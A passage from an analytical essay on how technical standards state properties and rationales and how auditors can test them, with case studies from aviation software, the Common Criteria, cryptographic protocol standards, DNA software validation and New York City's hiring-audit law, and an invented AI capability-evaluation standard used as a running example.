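The FAA has also explored the second design. A workshop it sponsored in December 2015 led to the Overarching Properties, which would give companies another route to approval without taking away DO-178C. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties a product would need:

- **Intent:** the recorded description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders want, including what regulations and the safety assessment demand.
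- **Correctness:** the product does what this description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

Holloway imagines an oracle called Quinn who is never wrong. If Quinn says that the three properties are sufficient for approval and that a product has all three, an official can approve it without knowing how the company built it. Real officials have to establish for themselves that the properties are sufficient and that the product has them.

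Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the properties to be sufficient. Since 2016, doubters had been challenged to describe a product that has all three properties but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. Holloway considers this suggestive but not proof. A counterexample is also hard to construct because Intent, by definition, covers whatever the regulations and the safety assessment require. Much of the difficulty therefore shifts to showing that a product has the properties.

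The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 on that problem. It tried criteria for judging products directly and for judging whether a company's processes would reliably yield products with the properties. European case studies completed in 2018 found both approaches deficient. The group then turned to requiring explicit arguments from applicants. Because the means were left open, applicants had to provide the reasoning that the committee would otherwise have provided.

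This has drawbacks for everyone involved. The consultancy Patmos' *Overarching Properties* page reports that the first public presentation of the approach, in 2016, caused confusion and raised concerns about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether it would save money. If every applicant writes a new argument, two officials may well reach different verdicts on similar products.

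Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, accept that checklists work well when a field agrees on both its objectives and how to achieve them. They recommend the Overarching Properties for new technologies, where applicants have to justify the objectives as well as the work done to meet them. In one of their examples, the developers of a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery's health established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness, because their data did not fully represent real conditions. A developer could have completed a list of tests without anyone noticing this gap.

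Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that the FAA and NASA are considering the approach as the basis for an alternative way to show compliance when existing standards can't assure the software, as with AI. They applied it to a hypothetical system that uses camera images to align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. They found the results promising but concluded that the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy.

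### What the reasoning adds to the property

A stated property is useful even if the standard doesn't publish its reasoning. Customers can see whether it is the property they need, and auditors know what would count as a false pass. In the invented standard, a statistician can calculate from the 1% limit and the requirements that a model with a 5% success rate could pass 36% of the time, without knowing why the committee chose 20 tasks.

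The reasoning shows where the mistake is and what would fix it. If the committee wrote that it was relying on 300 independent attempts, the fix is to use more tasks. If it meant to make a claim about only those 20 tasks, the requirements could stay the same and the stated property would have to change. A reader can't tell which the committee intended from the property and the requirements alone.

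Reasons matter more when nobody can measure the property. Kaur calculated that a tester may need tens of thousands of clean trials to show that a harm is very rare. If nobody can run that many, an auditor has little to examine except the argument that the requirements keep such harms rare. But reasons are also of limited use without a stated property. A committee can give a good reason for every requirement and still leave out the heating element, and a reader can't see that the list is incomplete without knowing what it is meant to achieve.

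### Objections and replies

The best-documented objection is that a committee that had to settle its reasons first might never publish anything. Holloway and Graydon, who tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C, recall that its committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed on few of the specific reasons for them and even fewer of the reasons for assigning them to levels. Some of the disagreements over a comprehensive rationale were intense.

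A committee whose members disagree about why a requirement is needed can publish more than one reason for it, including reasons that conflict. For example, the network-testing standard required ten attempts at each task and an average score. One member may have wanted ten attempts to make the average more stable, and another because a real attacker can keep trying. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the average score is 10% but the chance of at least one success in ten is 65%. The second member should therefore object to reporting only the average. A committee that agrees on "ten attempts" without discussing why will miss this problem. Holloway and Graydon suspect that missing reasons partly explain why assessors demand different things from applicants, so leaving the reasons out may only postpone the disagreement.

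A more ordinary worry is that publishing reasons takes time and adds length. *Rationales for Standards* favours publishing them, but outside the binding text, because binding text takes more effort to write and should be concise. Explaining the same point twice also creates opportunities for contradiction. The report that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C and its companion standard on software tools is 191 pages long, although much of that length comes from working backwards from a finished text.

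Committee members already know many of their reasons and could record them as they draft, whereas outsiders have to guess. *Rationales for Standards* cites a draft in the IEC 62443 series, on the security of industrial control systems, that changed "protect from" malicious code to "prevent and detect". The change might be stylistic, or it might mean that a company can no longer rely on an analysis showing that malicious code would do no harm. A sentence from the committee would have told every reader which was meant. A committee that lacks the resources for a full argument could start by stating its main assumptions, as some researchers also want AI evaluators to do.

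Published reasons might also help people game the test. A developer who wants a low score could read "we assume testers provide the usual attack tools" in a rationale and know exactly what to leave out. This objection is plausible, but no one seems to have made it in print in the debate over rationales. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, lists both transparent validation methods and protection against attacks among the components of an effective AI standard, but that isn't an argument for keeping reasons secret.

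That developer could have found the same loophole by reading the requirements, which must be public for people to follow them. Publishing the assumption also alerts assessors and customers to the loophole, and gives the committee a reason to close it by requiring the tools. Laboratories do have to keep the test tasks secret, but they can publish how they draw them, and why. Where a rationale would reveal an unrepaired weakness that attackers could exploit, the committee has a better case for delaying publication or for showing that part only to independent reviewers.

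A poor rationale could be worse than none if readers mistake a long document for a sound one. No author seems to have made this objection specifically to rationales in standards, but Holloway concedes that the usual ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and that even experienced people don't always find them straightforward to apply. Holloway and Graydon refuse to define a safety case as "compelling, comprehensible and valid", since a document can purport to be a good safety case and be none of these. The same caution applies to a standard's rationale, and it is a strong reason for the independent review that Knight recommends. But publishing no rationale carries a similar risk, because people already trust standards whose reasoning they have never seen, and a published argument at least gives critics something to refute, even if it is bad.

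Explanatory text might also acquire legal weight that its authors didn't intend. A court or regulator could treat a reason as an extra requirement, or a developer could use it to excuse departing from the standard's text. This objection, too, has no obvious published advocate, but standards bodies take precautions that would help address it. ISO specifies that if the explanatory part of ISO 26262 conflicts with another part, the other part applies. Holloway's guide to the Overarching Properties prints the binding words in a different typeface and asks readers to report any apparent conflict with the explanation.

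Such rules settle contradictions but not ambiguities. If a requirement has two possible meanings, an assessor will probably choose the one that fits the published reason, whatever the document says about the reason's status. In the network-testing standard, that could lead an assessor to reject a test without tools as unsuitable for estimating what an attacker could do. A committee that wants this result should explicitly require tools. Otherwise, a laboratory that has met every "shall" can fairly object to failing because of a note.

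## How can an auditor test the argument a standard rests on?

Most standards don't publish their full reasoning, so an auditor usually has to reconstruct the argument before testing it. Graydon and Kelly devised a method for doing this with software safety and security standards. The analyst writes down the standard's argument, criticises it, and then determines which problems are in the standard itself. When a committee can express requirements mathematically, an auditor can also try to prove that they ensure the stated property. Cryptographers have done this for several published standards and found errors in them.

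### Capturing the argument

The top-level claim in the argument is the conclusion that users want to draw from conformance to the standard. If people use the standard for two purposes, the analyst has to evaluate it separately for each.

The analyst next examines the requirements, each of which calls for some evidence and implies a claim about what that evidence shows. DO-178B, for example, requires a check for uninitialised variables, so the analyst records the claim that the code never uses a variable before giving it a value, and lists the review report as the evidence. The analyst then looks for the purpose of each group of requirements, often in a section's explanatory text, and uses these purposes to link the detailed claims to the main one.

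It is difficult to capture a standard's argument without improving it. An analyst who fills a gap with a sensible reason hides a flaw that the audit should find. Graydon and Kelly tell the analyst to keep the standard's own words wherever practical, especially where they are confusing. If the text lists several purposes for several requirements without matching them up, the captured argument should not match them up either. If the text skips a step, the captured argument should skip it too.

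The invented standard for web-server tasks, with its 20 tasks and 15 attempts at each, makes a short example. Suppose that buyers of a certified model want to conclude that it would be of little use to someone attacking web servers. The captured argument then looks like this, with "unsupported" marking each step for which the standard requires no evidence:

- The model would be of little use to an attacker (the claim users want).
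  - For six months, the model with the listed tools succeeds at this class of tasks less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence (the stated property).
    - The 20 tasks are a random sample of the class. Evidence: the record of the draw.
    - The model failed all 300 attempts. Evidence: the test logs.
    - The 300 attempts are independent of one another (unsupported).
    - A capable model could have succeeded in this test set-up, and the scoring would have recorded it (unsupported).
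    - Somebody will notice if the model or its tools change within the six months (unsupported).
  - Attackers will have no better tools than the listed ones (unsupported).
  - A success rate just under 1% is too low to be of much use (unsupported).

The last two gaps affect only the users' claim. The committee could fairly reply that it never promised anything about attackers with better tools. It can't give that reply about independence or the test set-up, because the stated property depends on them.

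### Eight checks

The analyst reviews the argument a few steps at a time and makes eight checks on each part. Applied to the invented standard, they might turn up the following:

1. *Could anyone misread it?* The standard doesn't define success. A laboratory could record a failure when the model finds a flaw in a server but doesn't manage to exploit it.
2. *What does it assume without saying so?* It assumes that attempts at the same task are independent.
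3. *Is each assumption necessary and reasonable?* The 1% figure needs this one, but researchers who repeated other tests found that attempts at the same task often end in the same way.
4. *Does it contain a well-known fallacy?* Concluding that a model can't do something because nobody saw it succeed is an argument from ignorance, unless the test would have revealed a success.
5. *Do lines of reasoning that look independent rely on the same thing?* All 300 attempts go through the same test software. If it blocks the model's commands, they all fail for one reason.
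6. *Does it leave out a practice that experts would expect?* The standard doesn't require a positive control with a model known to be capable.
7. *Does experience with similar systems count against it?* The analyst would look for models that passed a test like this and did better once someone gave them other tools.
8. *How strong is it overall?* Twenty tasks without a success can support a limit of about 14%, but not the stated 1%.

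The sixth check needs a stopping rule, since an analyst can always think of more evidence to ask for. Graydon and Kelly use ACARP, or "as confident as reasonably practicable". The analyst first judges whether the evidence is plainly sufficient for the risk or grossly insufficient. In the broad range between the two, the standard should require every useful form of evidence unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk multiplied by the expected gain in confidence. The analyst raises an issue if requiring the extra evidence would be reasonable in a large proportion of cases. For the other cases, the standard can allow developers to show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

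To apply ACARP to the invented standard, suppose that certifying a bad model leads to $20 million of damage. In the earlier example, 10% of submitted models were bad and 36% of those passed, so the expected damage is about $720,000 for each model submitted. Using 299 tasks once each would prevent nearly all of it. If the 279 additional tasks cost $2,000 each to write, the total is $558,000 and they are clearly required under the rule, even if the laboratory can use them for only one model. At $10,000 each, they cost $2.8 million, almost four times the expected saving, and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ACARP, they can be left out only if four times is "grossly" disproportionate, and Graydon and Kelly give no figure for that. They acknowledge that not everyone recognises the rule, but consider it the only reasonable one for general use.

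### Separating the standard's defects from the analyst's

An analyst can misread a standard, so the last step is to check each issue against the text. Graydon and Kelly call this issue sentencing. The analyst would drop the complaint that the invented standard never defines success if the definition appeared in another document that the standard makes binding. If an issue comes partly from the analyst's mistake but also reflects a real deficiency, the analyst rewrites the description and keeps the issue. The complaint about independence would stand unless the standard had another rule for choosing tasks on which the attempts really were independent.

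### The Common Criteria case study

Graydon and Kelly tried the method on a 2009 revision of version 3.1 of the Common Criteria. They chose this standard because it matters to a large international community and takes the indirect approach typical of safety and security standards. It was also a demanding test because reviewers had already been through the text several times and had apparently missed whatever the method found.

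Their main claim, drawn from the framework's own model of security, was that an evaluated product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". Beneath it they placed the assurance requirements, which set out what a developer must supply and what an evaluator must check. The framework groups these requirements into seven increasingly demanding Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7.

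Graydon and Kelly did not model the rules for evaluating protection profiles, because using a profile is optional and contributes no direct evidence that a product is secure. They also omitted requirements that belong to none of the seven levels, including those for products assembled from separately evaluated components, which need a different argument. The most debatable omission was the Common Methodology, a companion document that sets out the minimum evaluators must do. They excluded it because they thought a standard should be as clear as practicable without outside help. But evaluators do have the methodology, so the study covers only the standard's text, not evaluations as laboratories carry them out.

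Graydon did the analysis alone over several weeks. He had a general background in high-integrity systems but no particular expertise in software security, so he could not systematically make the seventh check, which draws on bad experience with similar systems.

He raised 173 issues. When he returned to the text, he discarded 52 of them (30%) because they came from how he had captured the argument, which left 121. Sixty were about missing or inadequate evidence, 28 were about misleading or inadequate explanations of what the evidence was for, and most of the other 33 were about vague wording.

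One of the more serious issues is that evaluators may examine source code that the developer did not use to build the product. At the higher levels, evaluators gain confidence in a software product partly by examining its code, which is pointless if it is the wrong code. The standard requires code from which someone could generate the product without further design decisions, and a system that supports automated production. Meeting these requirements does not show that the developer used that code or system. At the two highest levels, the evaluator must determine that the production procedures yield the product supplied for testing, but might overlook subtle differences. Graydon and Kelly suggest that developers automate their builds and keep the logs, which they think is practical even at lower levels. An AI evaluation standard would have a similar gap if it let a laboratory test one version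 of a model and the developer release another.

One objective also exceeds the requirements beneath it. At EAL 6 and EAL 7, the stated aims include "exhaustive" developer testing of every specified interface. The requirement is only for "complete" testing, which according to a note isn't strictly exhaustive, because nobody expects the tests to cover every possible value. At EALs 3 to 5, the interfaces only have to be "tested", a term the standard does not define. Graydon and Kelly say the Common Methodology gives this term its least rigorous possible meaning, so matching every interface to some test is enough.

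A third issue arises at EAL 7, where developers must prove that the product's design is a correct and complete refinement of its formal specification, but the standard doesn't require evidence that the proof is sound. Even simple proofs written and checked by hand can contain errors. Graydon and Kelly want developers to use an automated proof checker and to show that the checker and any translation tools are fit for the job.

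### How much the case study shows

The method would be useless if most of the issues it found came from guesses that analysts had to make while capturing the argument. Graydon and Kelly therefore set limits for the share of issues due to capture errors. Less than 10% would be excellent, and more than 90% would mean that the method was infeasible. The result of 30% passes, but the upper limit was so generous that a method producing five false alarms for every real issue would also have passed. The 30% is also one analyst's estimate of his own mistakes, since the same person captured the argument, criticised it and sorted the issues.

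Nobody independently checked the remaining 121. Graydon and Kelly know of no objective measure for issues in security standards and acknowledge that they can't prove theirs are interesting, so they print 15 for readers to judge. They also didn't compare the method directly with ordinary review. Their study shows that a structured reading found apparent problems that remained after several rounds of review, but another careful reader, given several weeks, might have found many of them without drawing an argument. A useful next test would give the same standard to several analysts, some using the method and some not, and compare their lists.

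How well the method transfers to other standards is also uncertain. Graydon and Kelly looked briefly at DO-178B and the functional safety standard IEC 61508. They found that DO-178B explains less about the purpose of its evidence than the Common Criteria does, so an analyst might have to guess. They would count the missing explanation itself as an issue.

None of the 121 issues is a known case of an insecure product passing evaluation. Graydon and Kelly accept that experienced evaluators might apply the Common Criteria correctly despite its flaws. An auditor who uses this method learns where a standard gives no good reason for confidence, but not how often products that meet it are insecure.

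Part of the subjectivity comes from inductive steps, in which the premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. Assessors are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Deductive steps are easier to settle because their conclusions must be true if their premises are, so it is worth finding out which steps in a standard's argument can be made deductive.

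### Proofs that repaired a standard

ISO/IEC 9798 contains protocols for entity authentication, which means checking that whoever is at the other end of a connection is who they claim to be. Many other standards require its use. By 2010, its committee had revised it several times to deal with weaknesses and ambiguities. *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication* (Basin, Cremers and Meier, 2012) then analysed the standard's 17 protocols at the request of CRYPTREC, a Japanese government committee on cryptography.

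A security proof needs an exact property and a model of the adversary. The standard said that the protocols should provide authentication in one or both directions and mentioned some relevant kinds of attack, but it didn't define authentication or specify what an attacker could do. Basin and colleagues therefore had to supply the definition and the adversary model.

They used the Dolev-Yao model for the attacker, who controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and invent messages, but can't decrypt anything or forge a signature without the key. They also distinguished several strengths of authentication. The weakest, aliveness, means that if Bob finishes a run of the protocol apparently with Alice, then Alice has at least done something. Agreement is stronger and also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the data they exchanged and on who played which role.

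A program called Scyther then searched for attacks automatically and found them on five protocols and two variants. None of the attacks involves breaking the cryptography. One of them works on a protocol in which Alice and Bob rely on a trusted third party, Pete, who shares a secret key with each of them. In a normal run:

1. Alice asks Pete for a key to use with Bob.
2. Pete creates one and sends Alice two encrypted copies, one for her and one for Bob.
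3. Alice forwards Bob's copy, along with a message encrypted under the new key.
4. Bob concludes that Alice is there, and replies.

Now suppose Pete sometimes takes part as an ordinary user, with Alice as the third party. Pete asks Alice for a key to use with Bob, and an attacker diverts the request back to Pete. In his other role as the third party, Pete treats it as a request from Alice and answers with the key that he and Alice share. That key is the same in both directions, so Pete can't tell that he is answering himself. He forwards Bob's copy, which names Alice. Bob concludes that Alice is present, although she has done nothing, so even aliveness fails.

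The standard never specified that a trusted third party doesn't also play the other roles, though most people would assume it. Graydon and Kelly's second check is meant to find unstated assumptions like this one. In the protocol analysis, a program exposed this assumption by constructing a case in which it was false.

In other attacks, Alice wrongly believes that Bob started a conversation when he was only answering one, accepts her own message back as a reply, or mistakes a name for a random number. Basin and colleagues point out that most implementations need only weak authentication, so these weaknesses will not lead to security breaches in them. But the protocols guaranteed much less than users might expect.

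They proposed three amendments. Every encrypted, signed or cryptographically checked part of a message must carry labels that identify the protocol and the part's position in it, so that nobody can pass it off as a different part. If a message leaves an optional field empty, the recipient must be able to tell which one. In the two protocols with the role problem, the trusted third party must not play any other role.

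Basin and colleagues then proved that the repaired protocols provide agreement on all the cryptographically protected data. One program generated the proofs in under 20 seconds, and the independent theorem prover Isabelle/HOL checked them in under three hours on an ordinary laptop. The result holds even if people run all the protocols at once with the same keys, as long as they keep keys used in one direction separate from keys used in both.

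Because the property and the adversary are defined exactly, a reader can see the limits of the proofs. They assume perfect cryptography, so they don't cover a weak cipher. They represent timestamps by random numbers. They establish "non-injective" agreement, which doesn't rule out replays, where one message from Bob leads Alice to complete several runs. The standard had named replay as a relevant attack, so a user who cares about it needs a further argument.

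According to the journal version, *Provably repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 standard for entity authentication* (2013), the ISO working group released an updated standard based on the findings. The proposed labels use identifiers that an annex assigns to each protocol. In a correction to Part 4, ISO/IEC (2012) specified that this annex is normative.

### When the standard does state its properties

A related standard, ISO/IEC 11770, covers protocols for establishing secret keys and, unusually, specifies which security properties each protocol provides. In *Improving the ISO/IEC 11770 standard for key management techniques*, Cremers and Horvat used Scyther to test these statements for 33 protocols and their variants, and found errors in the statements for seven protocols. Some of the attacks they found work only on certain implementations, but the standard did not exclude those implementations.

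One of the seven derives from a version of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, in which only the server proves its identity. The standard stated that each party could be sure that the other, and nobody else, had the key, but an attacker could contact the server and claim to be anybody. This error is easy to demonstrate because the standard stated a specific property. If it had merely called the protocol suitable for key management, the same attack would not have contradicted the text.

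Four of the other faulty protocols came from an older version of ISO/IEC 9798. The 9798 committee had adopted the repairs, but nobody had carried them over to ISO/IEC 11770, so similar attacks still worked there. A committee that borrows from another standard needs to know which of its own claims depend on the borrowed part, and a published rationale would help it find out.

The properties in ISO/IEC 11770 were still too loosely worded for a full proof. The standard said, for example, that one protocol provided explicit key authentication but not key confirmation, although its definitions seem to make the first include the second. It also didn't specify an adversary. Cremers and Horvat therefore could not reach firm conclusions about apparent inconsistencies like the one over key confirmation. They looked mainly for counterexamples to what the standard positively claimed, which an auditor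 can sometimes find even when a property is too vague to prove.

### A proof that was wrong

OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that nobody without the key can read them or alter them unnoticed. It was one of six methods in a standard published by ISO/IEC (2009), which listed confidentiality, data integrity and authentication of the data's origin as security objectives. OCB2 had a mathematical proof of security, and *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that researchers had studied it extensively and widely believed it to be secure because of such proofs. The paper then shows that an attacker who obtains the encryption of a single, almost entirely known message can forge another.

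OCB2 splits a message into blocks and encrypts each one using an ordinary cipher, E, and a secret mask, Δ, that changes from block to block. It combines them with the operation "exclusive or", written ⊕, which has the property that X ⊕ X = 0. In most places, OCB2 turns an input M into

Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ M)

but for the last block it omits the outer mask and uses

E(Δ ⊕ M)

Mixing the two formulas is safe only if the same input never goes through both with the same mask. If it does, anyone who sees both outputs can combine them so that the parts containing E cancel, leaving the secret mask Δ.

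The 2004 paper that introduced OCB2 identified this condition, but its author and later readers overlooked that OCB2 doesn't always meet it. An attacker can take a genuine encrypted message and send the recipient an altered, shorter version. A block from the middle of the original becomes the last block, so the recipient uses the second formula where the sender used the first.

Inoue and Minematsu's first report found that OCB2 still kept messages confidential. But in January 2019, the subcommittee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had shown that OCB2 did not guarantee confidentiality either, and advised people to stop using it. ISO/IEC (2020) removed OCB2 from the second edition and kept the other five methods.

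The mistake in OCB2 resembles the one in the invented AI standard, whose conclusion depends on independent attempts that its requirements don't secure. OCB2's conclusion depended on keeping two formulas apart, which the method didn't do. That condition had been in print for 14 years, so publishing an assumption is not enough unless someone also checks that the requirements satisfy it.

A proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL would have exposed the unproved condition, because it rejects a theorem until someone has proved every condition the theorem depends on. That is a strong reason to follow Graydon and Kelly's advice about automated proof checkers, although the formal model may still omit something about real use. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces allowing for a break* (2024) reports that the security proof for OCB2's successor, OCB3, also implicitly relies on a condition that can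 fail. This happens when the nonces, the numbers that users supply afresh for each message, are short. Users can then lose both confidentiality and authenticity until they change the key, even if they have implemented OCB3 correctly.

### What could anyone prove about an AI evaluation standard?

A committee can rarely define a property of an AI system as exactly as it can define agreement between Alice and Bob. The statistical rules are the best candidates for proof because they are already mathematical.

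Take the repaired version of the invented standard. The laboratory draws n tasks independently and at random from a fixed list, gives the model one fresh attempt at each, and passes it only if every attempt fails. Let q be the model's chance of succeeding at a particular task, which may differ from task to task, and let p be the average of q over the list. A randomly drawn task then produces a success with probability p, so the chance of passing is

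(1 − p)^n

With 299 tasks, a model whose success rate is 1% or more passes at most 0.99^299, or 4.95%, of the time. This proof doesn't depend on which tasks the model can solve. It covers both a model that always solves one task in a hundred and never the others, and a model that solves each task occasionally.

The same reasoning refutes the original version. With m attempts at each task, the chance of passing becomes

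(average of (1 − q)^m)^n

For a model that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, the chance of passing is still (1 − p)^n, however large m is. With 20 tasks, a model at the 1% limit could pass 82% of the time (0.99^20). Like the attacks Scyther finds, this is a specific case that meets every requirement but lacks the stated property.

Statistical rules need a model of the adversary too. A laboratory that wants to please its client could quietly draw new tasks whenever the model fails the test. With three tries, a model at the limit passes about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The theorem above is still true, but it covers only a single draw, and the standard doesn't limit the laboratory to one. A committee that tried to prove that its rule holds against a dishonest laboratory would discover this. It could then require laboratories to register each draw before testing and to report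 every run.

Proof could also help verify some of the software and records used in testing. A committee could specify exactly how to calculate a score from the logs, and a developer of testing software could prove that a program follows that specification. Matching digital fingerprints of the model files could show, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, that the tested and released models are identical. That would close the AI version of the source-code gap in the Common Criteria.

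Other steps in the argument cannot be proved because they depend on facts about the world. The theorem is about the tasks on the list, and no calculation can show that those tasks resemble the servers attackers will face, that the listed tools are the ones attackers will have, that the scoring program recognises every real success, or that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. A committee can write each of these into the theorem as an assumption, so that an auditor at least knows what to investigate. The auditor then has to criticise the assumption, as Graydon and Kelly do, or collect evidence about it.

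## Can an evaluation comply with a standard and still miss its purpose?

An auditor can also examine evaluations that meet a standard's requirements. If one falls short of the standard's purpose, the auditor can look for the wording that allowed this. Researchers have done this for a US standard on forensic DNA software and for a New York City law on hiring tools.

### A standard for DNA software

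Crime laboratories often analyse samples that contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares a mixture with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if somebody else did. The analyst has to supply some inputs, including an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture.

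Before using probabilistic genotyping software on real cases, a laboratory runs an internal validation study to find out which kinds of sample the software can handle. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020) sets requirements for these studies. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* that a judge deciding whether the software's output is reliable enough for a jury may treat compliance with a standard as a reason to admit the output, as a federal court did in *United States v. Anderson* in 2023. Other federal courts have excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

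Jin and colleagues searched a public repository and found five validation reports, all for a program called STRmix. They estimate that US laboratories have produced about a hundred. Two of the five come from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They date from 2016 to 2024 and run to more than 280 pages. Three predate the standard and only Maryland claims compliance, so Jin and colleagues asked whether each report could count as compliant.

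Jin and colleagues turned the "shall" statements about internal validation into questions, choosing the most permissive reading wherever the text was ambiguous. For example, the laboratory has to evaluate whether its sample types and numbers suit the software's intended use, so they asked whether any part of the report claims that the samples were appropriate. They considered two requirements impossible to fail. One of these forbids an internal study from going beyond the conditions in the "developmental" validation, which the software's developer usually carries out. But the standard defines developmental validation so broadly that it could include the internal study itself, and all five reports passed.

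The standard doesn't clearly state its goals, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They labelled passages from the standard and its factsheet and grouped them by five stages of an audit: choosing its scope, setting expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and reporting them. They concluded that a study should end by establishing which types of DNA sample the laboratory may use the software on. They then analysed the reports in the same way and returned to the standard to find the wording behind each gap.

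### What the compliant studies left out

A result in a real case depends on the analyst as well as the software, so Jin and colleagues think a study's scope should include both. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case would not know. In New York's later study, analysts estimated the number themselves. They set it too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software failed to identify true contributors in several such cases. The standard defines the system as "software, or software and hardware" and puts performance and user inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can therefore measure performance with the correct inputs, then change an input in another experiment without measuring performance.

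At the next stage, the laboratory needs to set expectations that the software could fail to meet. The standard defines validation partly as showing that a process meets "predetermined specifications", but it does not require the laboratory to write any. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly pointed to non-contributors up to 1.3% of the time and missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had not specified what it expected. Other reports described results as "high", "close" or "intuitive", which are too vague for almost any result to contradict.

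The standard requires laboratories to address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, but it can be read as allowing a different small set of samples for each. Maryland tested precision, the variation between repeated runs, on one four-person sample. New York's later study used eight samples with two to five contributors. All five studies tested accuracy only on one-person samples, which are among the easiest, although some two-person mixtures are also suitable under the standard. The standard requires "sufficient" studies without defining the word or requiring laboratories to define it.

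When the software made mistakes, the reports tended not to call them failures. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and its later one assumed, without an experiment to test it, that trained analysts would notice and correct certain errors. None of the reports used the errors to rule out any type of sample. Some reports set a range of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would report as inconclusive, but a false positive above 1,000 could still reach a jury. The standard describes studies as determining "limitations" but neither defines the term nor requires a laboratory to list the limitations it finds.

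Finally, the reports contained little that outsiders could check. They described mixtures as "varying" in their amounts and proportions of DNA, and one plotted several false positives without giving their exact values. The standard requires laboratories to document and keep their studies, but says only that the records "should" be detailed enough for others to reproduce the studies.

### The committee's purpose and the researchers' version of it

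These gaps exist only if Jin and colleagues have correctly identified the standard's purpose, and the committee could dispute parts of their account. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* says that validation must establish the range of DNA profiles on which the software works effectively, but also that such factsheets are not meant to interpret the standards they summarise. When a commenter on the draft asked for guidance about samples outside the tested range, the AAFS Standards Board replied that this belonged in a protocol for interpreting results, which a separate standard covers. Laboratories may therefore have set boundaries in documents that the researchers didn't examine. Jin and colleagues also have thin support for the goal that expectations should match those of the laboratory's customers, which they infer mainly from a sentence in the foreword about customers' confidence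 in the evidence.

Commenters warned the committee about the vague wording. One wrote that laboratories could fulfil the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate", and the committee dismissed this as non-actionable because it gave no specifics. Another asked for either a minimum number of samples or a rule for deciding whether a laboratory has enough. The committee replied that no single minimum could suit every laboratory. For example, a laboratory that tests a few four-person mixtures and decides never to interpret them doesn't need many samples. That is a good reason to reject a universal minimum, but the committee could still require each laboratory to justify its own number.

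If ASB 018 had stated that a conforming study establishes the types of sample on which the laboratory may use the software, an auditor could have compared that statement with the requirements and the reports. A report that met the requirements without establishing those types would then have been a false pass under the standard's stated purpose. Because ASB 018 contains no such statement, the report is a false pass only under a purpose that outsiders inferred. Stating the intended outcome makes a standard easier to criticise, but it also protects the standard from criticism for missing a goal the committee never had.

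The study can't show how common the gaps are. Five voluntary reports on one program are a small sample, and their similar language suggests that laboratories used the developer's template. One researcher made the initial judgements about compliance, and two of its authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. Anyone can still check the claims about the standard's wording, because the standard is free to read.

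Jin and colleagues recommend that committees state the intended outcome of each stage of an evaluation. The requirements should then specify who does what, the minimum work, and any preliminary steps, such as writing down the range of samples the laboratory intends to analyse. They also want committees to include people other than the standard's users. Laboratories naturally favour flexibility, while defence lawyers have reasons to ask for thorough documentation.

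### A hiring law with exact arithmetic

Precise requirements can also miss their purpose. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law's audit rules work like a technical standard, although the law itself isn't one.

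The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the rate at which the tool selects members of a group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The local law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.2 can complete the audit.

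The required ratios don't cover age. In 2023, a federal agency settled a case over a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and these ratios would not have revealed the problem. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

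For tools that score candidates, the rules compare how many people in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio for women is a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 candidates will interview no women.

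Even measuring compliance with the law has been hard. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York.

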